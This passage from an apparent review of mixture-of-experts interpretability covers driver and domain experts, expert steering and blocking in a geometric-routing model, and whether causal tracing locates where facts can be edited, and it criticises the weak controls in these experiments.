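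In all three models, the share of tokens that went to driver experts rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle, dropped, and rose again near the end. The researchers then multiplied the scores of each kind of expert by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. In mathematics, lowering the domain experts' scores reduced accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and lowering the driver experts' scores reduced it by 6.6. On the exam questions, lowering the domain experts' scores reduced accuracy slightly more, by 1.2 points compared with 0.8 for the driver experts.

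These results support a distinction between an expert's activity and its influence, at least for mathematics, but the evidence has weaknesses. Router scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it instead of raising it. In all three models, mathematics accuracy is identical to four decimal places whether the scores of domain experts or driver experts are raised, which looks like a copying error. Hu and colleagues also don't report a comparison with other experts that the router uses equally often.

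### Reading experts as a dictionary

Ternovtsii and Bilak's *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* went furthest in testing single experts for word categories. Their model, ST-MoE (short for Semantic Trajectory MoE), has 76 to 84 million parameters. It is unrelated to Google's ST-MoE, the source of the 2022 table, and is about fifty times smaller.

The model has eight layers, numbered from 0, with 1,024 experts in each. Every expert is as simple as possible. It reads one direction w(in) and writes one direction w(out):

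E(h) = w(out) · Swish(w(in)·h)

Each expert's output always lies along the same line, given by the vector w(out), so Ternovtsii and Bilak could multiply w(out) by the unembedding matrix and list the ten words the expert promotes most. Expert 71 in layer 3 promotes "six", "three", "four", "five" and "eight", and expert 733 in layer 5 promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". The published examples include no expert for colours or personal names.

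The paper calls these experts monosemantic "by construction", but one direction can promote several unrelated kinds of word. The researchers classed only about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts as clear specialists and 65 per cent as moderately polysemantic.

Automatic clustering of the experts' word lists split numbers into five groups: 1 to 9, 11 to 18, 20 to 30, ordinal words such as "third", and ordinal endings such as the "st" in "1st". Recent years formed another cluster.

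The dictionary lists the words an expert promotes as the next token, which may have little to do with the tokens it receives. For example, an expert that promotes "six" might be responding to "chapter". In 62 per cent of experts, the reading and writing directions were nearly perpendicular.

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether the routers respond more to grammar or to word frequency. Function words such as "the" and "of" are also the most common words, so a router that sorts words by frequency could seem to sort them by grammar. To separate the two, they added the 50 most common content words, such as "time" and "city". These should sit near the function words in the space the router uses if frequency matters most, and near rarer content words if grammar does. Grouping by grammar was clearer than grouping by frequency at all eight layers, and the difference tended to grow with depth. They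 found the same result with 15 pairs of function and content words that have similar frequencies.

The abstract describes this as a shift from frequency in early layers to syntax in deeper ones. That description is hard to reconcile with a test in which grammar did best at every layer, including the first.

### Steering towards numbers

Like the router with anchors in Ternovtsii and Bilak's four-layer model, this one selects experts by angle. To steer it, the researchers moved a token's position p, a vector of length 1, towards the position c of a chosen expert:

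p′ = (p + λc) / |p + λc|

With λ = 1, the new position is halfway between the token and the expert. On prompts suited to the category, steering towards a cardinal-number expert raised the probability of number words by 63 per cent. Steering towards expert 14 in layer 3, which belongs to the cluster for 1 to 9, raised the probability of small integers by 84 per cent. These are relative changes, so 63 per cent could mean a rise from 1 to 1.63 per cent. In another experiment in the same paper, the increase for cardinals was only 19 per cent.

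Steering doesn't isolate one expert either, because moving p changes its distance from all 1,024 experts. Steering one layer towards a time expert and a place expert at once reduced the increase in time words from 567 to 41 per cent.

Ternovtsii and Bilak then prevented the router from choosing certain experts. Blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7 per cent, and blocking one place expert lowered that of place words by 23.2 per cent. Blocking expert 1004 in layer 7, a cardinal-number expert, had no effect, which they attribute to the router rarely choosing it on the test prompts. The paper does not report blocking either of the two layer 3 experts described above. The experiments therefore show that steering can make number words more likely, but not that the model normally depends on any number expert to predict them.

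As a control, the researchers blocked random experts and found no effect. This is a weak control because the model uses only about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token. A random expert has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being among them, so blocking it will nearly always leave the computation unchanged. A fairer control would block experts that had received similar weight on the same prompts.

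In another experiment, they disabled whichever expert had the highest weight at each layer, whatever its category. The predictions diverged by an average of 0.232 at layer 0 and 0.162 at layer 6, compared with 0.139 when they blocked the time expert. Large changes are therefore not unique to experts with a clear label. To show that the label matters, the control would have to leave time words mostly unaffected.

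Even a fair test in one trained model would not show that every model needs such an expert. In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five different routing designs reached almost the same prediction quality.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, the dense 28-layer model, and found that the layer where a fact is stored is not necessarily the best place to change it.

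They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation swapping. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After random noise is added to the embeddings of the subject, the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher then copies hidden states from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability returns:

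effect = [p(restored) − p(noisy)] / [p(clean) − p(noisy)]

If the probability returns to 0.462, the effect is 0.5.

They changed facts with ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward matrix so that, for example, the model places a Madrid university in Sweden. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well these edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

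One reason is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. They conclude that tracing and editing test different things, and that tracing may still correctly identify where the hidden states carry a fact.

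Later results vary. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that choosing components by detailed manual analysis, rather than by causal tracing, let researchers edit facts about athletes with less harm to the model's other abilities. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing across the layers of two models that fill in text in no fixed order. The two measures correlated almost perfectly in LLaDA (ρ = 0.98) but only weakly in Dream (ρ = 0.33). In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), retraining only layers 24 to 31 of a Qwen model corrected an agent's failures nearly as well as retraining every layer, with about a fifth of the trainable parameters, but the results differed between model families.

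A successful edit can also make a location seem important when it has no special role. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with 7 billion parameters, then tried to make its answers more truthful by changing only those heads. When they added a fixed vector to each head's output, the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. For five of 24 heads picked at random, editing that head alone matched retraining across the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

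The same could happen with a supposed colour expert. If editing it changes how a model predicts colour words, the researcher still has to show that an equally well-trained edit to another expert would not have the same effect.
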